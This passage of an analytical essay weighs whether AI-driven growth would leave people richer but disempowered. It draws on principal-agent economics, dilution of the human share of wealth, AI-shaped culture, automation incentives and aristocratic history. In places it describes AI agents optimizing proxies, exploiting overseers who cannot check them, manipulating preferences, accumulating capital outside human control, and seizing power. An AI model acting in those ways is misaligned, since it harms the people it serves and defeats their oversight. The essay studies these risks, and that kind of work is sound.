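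Diminishing returns are common in real economies, and many of the things people value compete for land, energy and attention. But the theorem holds the limit on resources fixed, whereas the economy in the scenario grows fifty-fold. If the limit in the example rises from 100 to about 154, the system that optimizes only the proxy ends with a utility of 17.6, the same as at the start. If it rises to 400, which doubles the maximum amount of each thing people value, the system ends with 28.3. People are then much better off than at the start, though well short of the 40 they could have had.

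Growth does not refute the theorem, however, because a larger economy may also do more damage. If well-being could fall to −20 instead of stopping at zero, with the other attributes unchanged, utility would be about 8. Whether the future is better than today therefore depends largely on how far the omitted things can fall. Laws on clean water, safe food and minimum incomes limit that fall. People may still be better off than today if those laws keep working, but absolute disempowerment follows if they fail.

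The model also has only one robot, with a fixed goal. An economy contains millions of agents with different goals, and customers can leave a company that neglects something they notice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the robot's goal regularly can prevent the loss. At each step, the person tells the robot to work on the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, each step leaves them better off until the attributes are roughly in balance. In the example, the designers would stop the system at 20. The loss also disappears if the robot can leave the omitted attributes as they are, although it is hard to tell a machine not to touch many things that nobody has listed.

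A person can make regular corrections only if they can see the state of the world. A government that can count homeless people can correct its housing policy. The parents with the photographs see the herons but not the wetland, so they can't tell what to correct.

### Whether cleverer agents cost more

The economist Robin Hanson thought economics gave little support to Christiano's story. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he separated agency rents, which an agent earns beyond the pay needed to hire it, from agency failure, where the principal gets less of what they want. He found it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity, so that people who did twice as much through their agents would gain and lose about twice as much.

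In the rule of thumb, this means that e stays at 0.6. If people then hold claims to half of an economy fifty times today's size, the score is 25 times today's, at 15 instead of 1.0. On Hanson's view, the gradual-loss scenario would therefore be a very large improvement on the present.

Hanson listed what makes agents harder to manage, according to the research: hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, dislike of risk, agents who have few substitutes, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Intelligence was not on the list, and in most models agents are perfectly rational, yet the losses are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer advisers. Hanson thought that anyone who considered AI radically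 different should have to argue for that view.

Christiano replied that these models assume an infinitely clever principal too. When economists do model a difference in ability, he said, they usually treat it as a difference in information, which is what creates agency costs. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information have this effect, such as knowledge of how hard the agent is working. He said that existing models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents don't show huge additional rents, and asked Christiano for one that did.

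Another commenter objected to the comparison. In a standard model, a rational principal can always decline to hire an agent, so the principal never ends up worse off than without one. Such a model cannot show that people would lose from delegating to AI, because its assumptions rule this out.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the research and consulted several economists. They report that they searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists usually study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Carlier and Davidson also found the models "brittle", meaning that a small change in the assumptions can change the conclusion, so a result about salespeople may not carry over to AI.

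Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave the example of someone who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture and store the gas. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the principal has unknowingly offered a reward for using it. Garrett said that economists rarely write down such models because the conclusion is immediate, and that the lack of models isn't evidence that such cases can't happen.

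In a comment on Carlier and Davidson's post, Hanson rejected their complaint as generic, since people can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions. He also said he had not claimed that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano, only that the burden of argument was on the other side. Another reader noted that the review's main finding was an absence of papers, but that it did not explain how the search was done. Still, Hanson had appealed to a large body of research, and very little of it seems to concern principals who are much less able than their agents. The research gives no good reason to expect e either to collapse or to stay at 0.6.

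Carlier and Davidson mention Ben Garfinkel's point that since the Industrial Revolution people have relied on ever more proxies and pursued them ever harder, while life has kept improving. This historical evidence is probably the best on Hanson's side. But throughout that period, the people pursuing the proxies were no cleverer than the people checking them, and, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions could not run without human workers.

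Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his "protector", Richard III, and was probably killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya at ten, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong concluded that agency costs are modest only where institutions are strong enough to punish betrayal. One reader pointed out that these examples prove little unless advisers deposed children more often than adults, and nobody in the discussion had figures on that. Carlier and Davidson replied to Armstrong that people who could not enforce their contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. The parents' charity is a counterexample, if such charities are possible, because the parents never notice the breach.

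### Richer, but with a smaller share of influence

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. In his scenario, ordinary rents would slowly make AI systems richer, and people would have to share the world with a competitor. He said that "humans are better off in absolute terms unless conflict leaves them worse off", and compared this with the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans richer as long as the two countries do not fight. His concern was that people also care about their fraction of influence over the future.

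On this reading, unless there is a war or a struggle over scarce resources, Christiano agrees with Hanson that people would be better off than today. Carlier and Davidson thought the original essay did not make this entirely clear and considered Hanson's interpretation reasonable. Hanson objected that advisers manipulating investors is an agency failure, regardless of how anyone's share of wealth changes.

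I think both descriptions can be true of the same family.

Christiano's reply is about wealth, which is Y × s in the rule of thumb, and does not address e. The parents are better off in his sense, even though their donations and votes achieve almost nothing.

Another of Christiano's answers to the story of the twelve-year-old was that the child may gain from cleverer advisers but suffers when the king next door gets them too. The rivalry between the kingdoms then becomes too complicated for either ruler to follow, and both have to leave more and more to their advisers. Carlier and Davidson accept in a footnote that, in wartime, it could similarly make sense for each side to hand control to an AI it does not fully trust, even though humanity as a whole loses. A comparison limited to one principal and one agent would leave out this harm.

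Competition between agents could work in people's favour. Agents can usually demand larger rents for more complex and opaque tasks, but AI systems are easy to copy, and Carlier and Davidson suggest that principals could make many near-identical agents bid against each other. Wei Dai doubted that imperfect monitoring would produce any rents under enough competition, and Carlier and Davidson changed their text to say that AI agents "could" earn rents, rather than that they would.

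However, low rents do not guarantee good service. If a thousand charities compete for the parents' donation and the parents can judge only photographs, the charity with the best photographs wins. Competition may force it to work for almost nothing, but that does not improve the wetland.

### Shareholders who understand little

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors said they had very little sense of what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies either. A critic agreed, but thought this counted against the paper. Companies still act largely in their shareholders' interests despite this, so by default the critic expected AI-run companies to pass most of the surplus to their owners too. Shareholders could probably then spend it on art, or on something as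 odd as filling the world with happy lizards, if they wanted to. The critic thought something else would have to go wrong for everyone to lose out, and could not see what that would be.

Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that owners can do well while knowing little about the business because managers and investors each specialise in what they are good at. Organisations separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them, so shareholders don't have to understand the business as long as someone who does is checking the managers. Fama and Jensen saw this arrangement in partnerships, mutual funds and non-profit bodies as well as in large companies.

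AI systems could do far more of this checking than human auditors, at a much lower price. Tom Davidson, Carlier's co-author, has argued that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as they now rely on venture capitalists, and that only fairly serious misalignment would make this fail. But the owners also need a way to tell a good checker from one that has learned to look good. If all the available checkers were trained on the same ratings, hiring a second one would not help much.

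The comparison with shareholders is most convincing where owners want something they can easily verify. A dividend, like the sack of rice, is easier to check than a wetland, and an investor who doesn't receive one can sell. Present-day capitalism therefore gives good grounds for expecting AI-run companies to keep paying their owners, and for expecting the money to keep buying ordinary comforts, as long as people keep their property. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting the companies to carry out their owners' larger wishes, so a family could be rich and still be frustrated that those wishes weren't met.

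### Agents who shape what people want

All of these models take people's wants as given. For example, the teacher may ignore what the school wants but cannot change it. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this leaves out something important, because culture largely determines what consumers want. Whoever produces most of the culture would then set the preferences that the economy satisfies.

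Kulveit argued that influencing a rich person's views does not take much money. Some anonymous accounts in right-wing political debate on American social media belong to people in India and Pakistan, who write for the income and have almost no economic power. He believes that they influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Kulveit offered this as an intuition and gave no evidence that the accounts had changed Musk's mind.

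Davidson replied that people would own and control the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control how culture influences their preferences. He added that bad ideas tend to weaken those who hold them. If some fashion left a powerful person addicted to a phone, that person would lose power to others, and the fashion would not spread among the powerful.

Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, asked why people already produce clickbait. Many owners would tell their systems to earn money or influence however they could, and those owners might well own shares in the companies competing to make the most tempting material. This seems to me the weak point in Davidson's reply.

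The parents in the scenario probably hold shares in several media companies. They receive part of the profits, but their holdings are too small to give them any control over what their children watch. Even if everyone owned part of the industry, there could still be no one able to change how it affected its audience.

A more hopeful argument is that people might need only a small share of the media to support their interests. Suppose groups who want humans to stay in charge pay for 1% of the AI systems that produce content, and groups who want AI to take over pay for the other 99%. If a modest budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, both sides' content would be equally engaging, and people could choose the message they preferred. But people would have to be able to find the 1%, which is doubtful if somebody else controls the software that selects what they see.

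Even an honest adviser may be unable to avoid influencing its client. One commenter pointed out that when a choice has a good consequence and a bad one, an AI system can make either more prominent, and what the client wants will depend on which it emphasizes. Two parents who ask whether to move to another city might decide to go if they hear about the schools first, but to stay if they first hear about the friends they would leave. The adviser has told them nothing false, and they may have had no settled preference for it to follow.

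This makes effectiveness harder to define. If the parents lose interest in real wetlands and come to prefer virtual ones, which cost almost nothing, their money gets them everything they want. An economist would record a great improvement using their new preferences, but a complete failure using their old ones. Asking what they would want if they were well informed does not settle which preferences to use, since they may already know that the herons are virtual. Whether to count wants that somebody else has manufactured is an ethical question, but researchers can at least use experiments on social media to test whether people regret what they were led to choose.

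## Whether people would go on owning the economy

Under the rule of thumb, people have a legal claim to half of an economy fifty times the size of today's. If the human share, s, were 1% instead, their claims would be worth half of today's output. At an effectiveness of 4%, the score would then be 0.02, a thirtieth of today's, and most people would be in absolute disempowerment. People's share could fall this far without theft or any change in property law if other holdings grew faster than theirs.

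### How owners can lose ground peacefully

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in January 2025 that humanity's share of the economy would by default shrink quickly, even in a peaceful future where people start out owning all the capital, the law protects them and AI systems do the work. Others expect humanity to live comfortably in such a world on rents and dividends. Millidge's precedent was the landed aristocracy, whose share of the economy shrank during the Industrial Revolution.

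Fast growth tends to happen in a few new industries, mostly in new firms. An index fund holds established companies, so it misses much of this growth. No fund holds every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. A new firm that makes money early also needs little outside investment, so its founders keep most of the shares.

Investors also cannot charge for profits they don't foresee. Suppose an AI agent borrows $1 million from people at 10% interest for a project that turns out to earn 40%. The lenders would have asked for more if they had known. The agent keeps $300,000, which it can invest the following year without asking anyone. Millidge compares this with a monopolist who charges everyone the same price and so collects less than some customers would have paid. A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent, but investors in an unfamiliar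 industry don't know what it will earn. Millidge adds that managers control a company much more closely than its owners do, a problem known as agency cost.

He guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value created in a growing economy. If the economy grows at 20% a year and people's holdings grow at half that rate, 10%, then after t years the human share is (1.10 / 1.20)ᵗ of its starting value. It halves about every eight years.

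| Years | Human portfolio | Whole economy | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 42% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 38 | 18% |
| 30 | 17 | 237 | 7% |
| 50 | 117 | 9,100 | 1.3% |

In the rule of thumb, the human portfolio is Y × s. After thirty years it is 17 times its original size, so people are better off than today as long as their claims remain more than about 6% as effective as they are now. Dilution alone therefore does not make people poor. Millidge accepts this, and thinks almost everyone could live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero.

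The danger to living standards comes from the cost of things that machines cannot make more of, such as land. Suppose a family spends 5% of its income on ground rent, and rents rise as fast as the economy while its income rises more slowly, in line with its portfolio. The same plot takes 68% of its income after thirty years and all of it after about 34, even if gadgets remain affordable. A family that owned its land would avoid this problem, so what people own matters as well as how much.

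Millidge also argues that any leak eventually leaves the original owners with a negligible share, because even a loss of 1% compounds. This is true, but it may take a very long time. If the economy grows 20% a year and people miss only 1% of that growth, their holdings grow 19.8% a year and their share takes about 415 years to halve. His conclusion therefore depends on the leak being large, and on AI systems receiving what leaks out. The industrialists who overtook the landowners were people, and if human founders take the gains from AI, wealth moves between people and the human share stays the same.

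### Advisers who invest for people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), Tom Davidson argued that if AI systems earn no wages and own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He also saw no reason why competition would push AI systems towards owning capital, since a person can compete as hard as anyone else by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

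Millidge similarly concedes that he sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents instead of ones that strictly follow people's wishes. But he thinks independent agents might still arise through mistakes, because hostile people build them on purpose, or because firms give their systems a little more autonomy each year.

Davidson's idea that AI systems could invest for people, as venture capitalists do, also solves the problem of new industries. If people's AI advisers were as good as any other investor's, people's investments would earn as much as anyone else's.

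But equal returns would not keep the human share constant. People spend part of what they earn, while an AI-run fund with no human beneficiaries could reinvest everything. If all capital earns 20% and people spend half of their return, their portfolio grows at 10% while the fund can grow at 20%, so the table applies again.

Davidson argues that because anyone can make more copies of an AI system by adding computing power, competition should push an AI worker's pay down towards the cost of running it. If its pay covered only electricity and chips, it would have nothing left to invest. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic replied that by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their expenses. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage.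 Davidson agreed that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

The same critic pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advisers. Private companies sell shares in closed rounds, and the law generally keeps small investors out. This point is now partly out of date, because Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* Small investors can now buy its shares, but they missed the growth before it went public.

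Another participant objected that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they cannot explain how AI systems would overtake people as investors. The rules would favour whoever was allowed into the closed rounds. This seems right. Closed rounds give us reason to expect that a few people will own most of the economy, but little reason to expect that people will stop owning it. Davidson himself thought that AI would strongly concentrate economic power among people.

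### When shares are the only income

A share has value only if a court will enforce its owner's claim. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit argued that people in Britain and America think of property rights as very stable but forget that the state has to uphold them. If everyone lives on dividends or on taxes from AI companies, much more depends on the state. Davidson asked why this would be any different from today, when property already depends entirely on the state.

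The critic answered that wages protect people who lose their savings. Someone who can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may. At present most adults can work for pay if their investments fail, which limits the harm that a single theft, crash or bad law can do to them. The household with the heron photographs has no such fallback, so a bad year that would wipe out an employed couple's savings could leave this family without food.

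Kulveit and colleagues' argument about rentier states makes this more worrying, since a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. It would still have a strong interest in protecting the companies, but not necessarily their shareholders, because a company can run just as well after its shares change hands.

The best protection for small owners may be that they hold the same kind of property as large ones. A government that seized the shares of ordinary families would alarm billionaires with similar portfolios. This protection is weaker if the law can separate the two groups, for example by cancelling holdings below a certain size or those in public pension funds. But a rich state with secure courts would have to change a lot before it could cancel holdings this way, and voters would have time to notice.

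### Who has shares to lose

The scenario's family owns a large portfolio, but most people today do not. The World Inequality Report 2022 estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76% of the world's household wealth, while the poorer half owned 2%. The poorer half received 8.5% of the world's income, mostly from work.

These figures give a rough idea of how much growth would be needed for income from ownership to replace wages. Suppose that wages disappear and all the income that goes to people is divided in proportion to present wealth. The poorer half of humanity would then receive 2% of it instead of 8.5%. Their income would match today's once people's total claims, Y × s, reached 4.25 times today's output. At the 25 times assumed in the rule of thumb, they would have nearly six times their present income. But this is an average, and many of them own nothing. The others often own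 a house, a field or some animals, which would earn less than shares in an AI company.

Share ownership is more common in the United States. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of families owned shares in 2022, including those in retirement accounts, and that the median holding among them was about $52,000. A 5% return on that is $2,600 a year. To replace a salary of $70,000, the holding would have to grow about 27-fold, which takes roughly 35 years at 10% a year. A typical shareholding family might do well in the long run and still be unable to pay its bills if the salary disappeared in the fifth year.

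Workers already seem to get a smaller share of the growth from AI than of other growth. In an April 2026 study summarised in Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie*, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared American industries with more and less exposure to AI from 2017 to 2024. They found that labour received about 29% of the additional output from AI, compared with its usual share of about 60%. Employment rose in the exposed industries overall, but where AI could do tasks independently, employment showed no significant change and total pay fell.

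Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. Truthdig describes an extreme scenario published by Anthropic, in which the American economy grows by 15% a year and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. After four years at that rate, the economy would be 75% larger and total pay about 31% higher. But nearly one in five knowledge workers would have no job, and the rise in total pay would not help people who had no pay.

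### A richer generation with poorer grandchildren

Everything so far assumes that the economy grows. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes how better machines might eventually shrink it, even if people owned everything throughout.

The model economy has two kinds of workers. High-tech workers can write code or provide services, while low-tech workers, such as musicians and priests, can only provide services. Code and physical capital together produce goods without any other labour. Each person lives for two periods of perhaps 30 to 40 years, working in the first and living on savings in the second. Nobody leaves anything to their children.

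At the start, code lasts for only one period. Then a technical advance lets 70% of it survive into the next. Programmers can now sell the future rights to their code as well as its immediate use, so wages jump by 11% and national income soon rises by 16%.

The next generation of programmers has to compete with code left by earlier generations. As old code accumulates, employers need less new code and wages fall. Workers save out of their wages, so they save less, and they spend some of their savings on old code instead of machines. After six periods, the economy has over 50% more code but 65% less physical capital. In the long run, wages are 32% below their starting level and national income is 13% below. People who were young at the time of the advance gain the equivalent of 14% in lifetime well-being, while those born in the long run lose 17%.

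In the model in Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, ownership does not protect later generations because they are born owning nothing. Their parents and grandparents own the machines and the code, and spend the proceeds before they die. In more usual models, families care about their descendants and leave them enough wealth to buy what the machines produce. He thinks such generosity is rare in rich Western countries, where older people leave their heirs large public debts and environmental damage.

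The result depends heavily on how much people save. In the simulation above, young people save a fifth of their resources. If they save 95% instead, national income peaks at 41% above its starting level and settles at 18% above it, while wages end only 1% lower.

The assumption about inheritance seems too harsh for the household in the scenario. Its fortune doubles every few years, so even fairly selfish parents might die before they could spend it all. The model also leaves out other sources of growth. Steady growth of 1% a year adds 35% in thirty years, which would more than offset a fall of 13%, although people would still be poorer than they would have been without the advance. Only people write code in this economy, so we can learn little from it about machines that improve themselves. By the time Kotlikoff wrote about the paper, a decade after the first draft, several journals had rejected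 it as "too conjectural", and he hoped they were right.

### Companies that dismiss their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a faster way for owners to hurt themselves by replacing workers with AI. In its model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each decides what fraction of its workers to replace. Dismissed workers spend less, including on this product. If there are seven firms, a firm that dismisses a worker bears only a seventh of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

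Let w be the wage, c the cost of having AI do the same work, N the number of firms, and ℓ the spending that the industry loses for each worker replaced. A further number, k, describes how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. Each firm then does best for itself by automating the fraction

(w − c − ℓ/N) / k

of its jobs, whatever the other firms do. Together, the firms would make the most profit at

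(w − c − ℓ) / k

In one of the paper's examples, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, k is 1 and there are seven firms. Workers spend half of their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their old pay from new work or benefits, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Each firm replaces 65% of its workers, though all of them would have made more profit if each had replaced 35%. Every firm can foresee this, but none can prevent it by replacing fewer workers, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would also give up the savings.

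Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation leaves both workers and owners worse off than restraint would. But owners can still be better off than they were before AI. In the illustration, workers lose almost half their income, while profits rise by nearly 2% of the original wage bill. With restraint, workers would have lost a quarter and profits would have risen by about 6%. Owners can also end up worse off than before if AI is easy to install but only slightly cheaper than the workers, because the lost spending then exceeds the savings.

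The trap shrinks only slightly if the workers are also the shareholders, as they are in the scenario. Even if every firm gave all its profits to workers, the firms in the illustration would still automate 61% of jobs, because workers would spend only half of that money in the industry.

The basic model has only one industry, fixed wages and owners who spend nothing on that industry's product, although they might spend their dividends in other industries. The money measure also ignores how much a dollar buys, so, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, it understates what people can consume when AI raises output and prices fall. The model is therefore better evidence that firms would automate too fast than that people would end up poorer than today.

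### Growth that reaches owners, and sometimes everyone

Most growth models are more favourable to people who own capital. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and data each produce only limited growth alone, but together they reinforce each other and growth becomes unbounded. More data makes capital more productive and lets it take over more tasks, until capital dominates production and labour has almost no role. Owners of capital would then receive nearly all the income from an enormous economy, and people who had only their labour to sell would depend on the generosity of others.

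Workers without capital might gain as well, at least for a time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people do. In this model the growth rate of wages is

(growth of output − rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks) / σ

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Take σ to be 0.5 and let output grow by 10% a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 6% a year, wages rise by 8%, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable faster than they disappear. If it shrinks by 12%, wages fall by 4%. When automation stays ahead of investment for long enough, wages collapse to a fixed floor.

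*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that cannot borrow freely. In one case, productivity gains lead to more capital. A household that starts with little capital still pays for its consumption mainly out of wages and transfers, because a small holding earns little. The return on each dollar of capital also falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Such a household may therefore gain little from a national boom in investment income.

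These models reach different results from *Robots Are Us* largely because they rest on different assumptions about saving and further growth. Neither they nor *Robots Are Us* shows that AI systems would take ownership from people. In almost all of these models, people own the capital by assumption, so the models are more useful for studying which people would be rich.

### Taxes and transfers

If most people own too little to live on, a government could tax those who own a lot to support them. In an economy fifty times the size of today's with the same population, giving everyone today's average income would take only 2% of output, so cost alone would hardly be an obstacle.

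Davidson proposed that if AI systems did earn substantial wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. His critic expected this to be about as hard as taxing corporations, because AI systems could combine into large legal organisations and blur the difference between pay, consumption and investment. An AI system that wanted more computing power for its own purposes could describe the purchase as a business expense. Davidson found this plausible, and noted that the problem could arise even if AI systems received no wages.

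The design of a tax matters more for slowing automation than for supporting people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that a basic income or a tax on profits would leave the rate of automation unchanged, while a charge on each automated job would correct it. In their example with seven firms, this charge would be 30% of the wage. But they point out that a basic income does raise the minimum standard of living. A government could therefore prevent absolute disempowerment with a policy that does nothing to slow automation.

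In the economy that Benzell and colleagues model in *Robots Are Us*, redistribution could prevent the long-run loss if it was closely tailored to people's skills and generation. Blunter measures could backfire. For example, requiring all code to be open source could leave later generations worse off.

Millidge expected people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thought the growth of welfare states made it fairly likely that governments would share out some of the surplus. Recipients would then depend on a state that no longer needs them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about this shift of burden. Davidson suggested that the state could avoid deciding every year whether to keep paying by giving everyone some capital from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the interest. A later government could still reverse this, but it would have to take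 away people's property instead of cutting a benefit.

Such an endowment could provide a permanent income without preserving people's share of the economy. If people spent all the interest, the fund would stay the same size, and in an economy growing at 20% a year, its share of the economy would halve about every four years. To hold their share, people would have to reinvest as much as everyone else, including any AI systems that didn't need to buy things like food.

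## Historical groups that kept property or rank and lost influence

Families have lived well on a shrinking share of the economy before. British peers kept large fortunes after losing most of their political power. European kings kept their palaces, and the citizens of some oil states live comfortably under governments that hardly need their work or their taxes. The peers' history is mainly relevant to s, the share of the economy that people own. The kings' history is more relevant to e, since a king may hold great formal powers and be unable to use them. The oil states are relevant to whether a government keeps looking after people it does not need.

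### The British aristocracy

In January 2025 Matthew Barnett, commenting online on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, gave the aristocracy as his main example of a harmless loss of power. Aristocrats lost influence as a class because of the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live any worse, and most other people gained. (He also thinks that the gains of AI systems might count in the balance.)

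Beren Millidge uses the same history to warn about dilution. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, and within one or two centuries they were minor players. He adds in a footnote that many of their descendants probably live no worse than they would have without industry. He thinks it is probably better to be slightly rich today, with a house in the country, than to have been a powerful lord several hundred years ago. He and Barnett mostly agree about comfort but disagree about how much the lost power matters.

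Probate records, which give the value of a dead person's estate, can be used to test both accounts. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, looked for the estates of all 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period and found 3,074. In 2018 pounds, the average estate was worth about £12 million, and the median peer died a millionaire in every decade. According to a summary in The Conversation, the average fell from over £20 million early in the twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then rose to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

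The average peer's fortune lost about a quarter of its buying power over the same century. British output per person more than quadrupled in that time, so the fortune shrank by more than four fifths relative to output per person. Barnett could cite the loss of buying power, and Millidge the larger relative decline.

The timing doesn't fit Millidge's argument well. Bond and Morton date the decline to the years after the First World War, and *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) dates the serious decline to after the Second World War. Between the wars, businessmen with new titles, who were much richer than the old landed families, kept the peers' average wealth up. On either dating, Britain had been an industrial country for generations before its peers grew poorer. However, the records begin in 1858, so we can't use them to measure how far landowners fell behind in the first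 decades of industrialization.

The records also cast doubt on Millidge's explanation that owners of old capital miss the growth in new industries. Farming did badly after 1878, and some landowners lost as much as half of their agricultural income within twenty years. But peers' estates did not shrink in those years, and Bond and Morton found no link between the value of the estates and the price of farmland. They infer that peers had already moved much of their money out of land. This is plausible, though probate records give only an estate's total value, not its contents.

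When the British aristocracy lost wealth, the rest of the rich did too. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Parliament doubled the top rate of inheritance tax to 40% after the First World War, and the rate reached 80% by 1950. Peers who inherited their titles after the first of these increases left estates nearly £10 million smaller on average, although some of the difference had probably gone into gifts and trusts that probate does not record. Wars and elected governments seem to have reduced these fortunes more than the market did. If so, owners with good advisers may be able to move their wealth into new industries as they grow, as Tom Davidson expects, but the state could still take much of it.

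Averages also don't show how badly some families did. Bond and Morton found no record for about a quarter of peers, some of whom may have died with too little to need one. Wealth among peers became much more unequal after the First World War, and only the richest shared in the recent recovery.

Aristocrats' lives grew longer while their class lost power. *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* (Kendall, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compares the children of English kings, queens, dukes and duchesses with the general population. Life expectancy at birth was similar in both groups until about 1750, when the ducal families began to live longer. *Historical Heresy*, a blog post that quotes a summary of similar data, gives the gap as about 20 years by 1850–74.

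Kendall and colleagues doubt that better medicine for the rich was the reason. Before 1750, young ducal children died at least as often as other young children, probably because their families hired wet nurses and their mothers gave birth almost every year. Breastfeeding by mothers then became fashionable among the rich. Ducal children aged 5 to 14 had nearly always been less likely to die than commoners' children of the same age, as one would expect given their better food and housing.

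Rahal, Reeves and Tropf, in *The Legacy of Longevity*, followed more than 127,000 descendants of the British aristocracy. They found that the general population caught up with them in length of life around the time of the 1946 act that created the National Health Service, and that the gap has begun to reopen since the 1980s. The sons of aristocrats fared comparatively badly in both world wars. Even so, the long-run record on wealth and length of life supports Barnett, because British aristocrats became less important without becoming poor or sickly.

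British peers lost political power. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes much of this loss to new political parties and to limits on the House of Lords, where peers sat by right. The Lords could block almost any law until 1911, when Parliament reduced this to a power to delay. In 1999, Parliament removed most hereditary peers from the Lords. Their money and connections probably still gave them some influence.

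Britain is also a favorable example. Russia's revolutionary government took the nobility's land without compensation in 1917. In 1945 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany did the same to the Junkers, the landowning nobles of the east. Aristocrats elsewhere kept their comforts only where the people who displaced them chose to respect property.

Even the British case differs from the scenario in effectiveness. A duke in 1950 had less say in government than his grandfather, but his doctor still treated him and his builder still mended the roof. The industrialists and workers who had overtaken him also wanted medicine and sound roofs, so economic growth improved the things he bought. Aristocrats could also join the groups that were overtaking them, as the Duke of Marlborough did in 1895 when he married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress who brought him $2.5 million in railway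 shares. The dukes' experience is good evidence that people can lose influence and stay comfortable, but it is little evidence of whether the wetland would exist.

### Kings with formal powers

Jan Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to bodies that collected customs duties in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The king has practically no such say now. Kulveit argues that an institution can go on collecting income in somebody's name long after that person has lost control of it.

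The British monarchy has had a comfortable living in exchange for political power. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's lands for a fixed yearly allowance, and later monarchs have had similar arrangements.

One critic, in the online discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne but had to accept tighter limits, and when James II defied Parliament again, he lost the throne to a rival who gave up more power. The crown later lost its American colonies over an unpopular tax, and then the French executed Louis XVI. After that, the critic wrote, British kings wisely agreed to what Parliament asked. The AI equivalent would be machines that seize some countries by force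 while the others surrender, which would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The critic is right about the decisive battles, but those battles do not explain the whole decline. William III, who replaced James II in 1689, still chose his ministers and vetoed bills. Queen Victoria had no usable veto and little choice of ministers, although no revolution had succeeded in Britain between their reigns. Much of the change came through custom and the growth of organised parties, though kings knew what had happened to Charles I and Louis XVI. The critic also allowed for a peaceful cause: the best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them came to believe sincerely that they should give up power.

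Another participant questioned how much power kings had to begin with. A medieval king legally outranked his lords, but he depended on them, and they could remove him if he became too unpopular. Kings therefore lost less power than their titles suggest. Shareholders and voters today may also have less power than their legal rights suggest, and so less to lose.

The English royal family did fairly well by at least one measure as the monarchy lost power. In the 1600s, its life expectancy at birth was about 25 years, some ten years below that of ordinary families. In the 1700s it was about 49, more than ten years above theirs. Changes in health and child-rearing are more likely causes than constitutional law, but the loss of power did not prevent the improvement.

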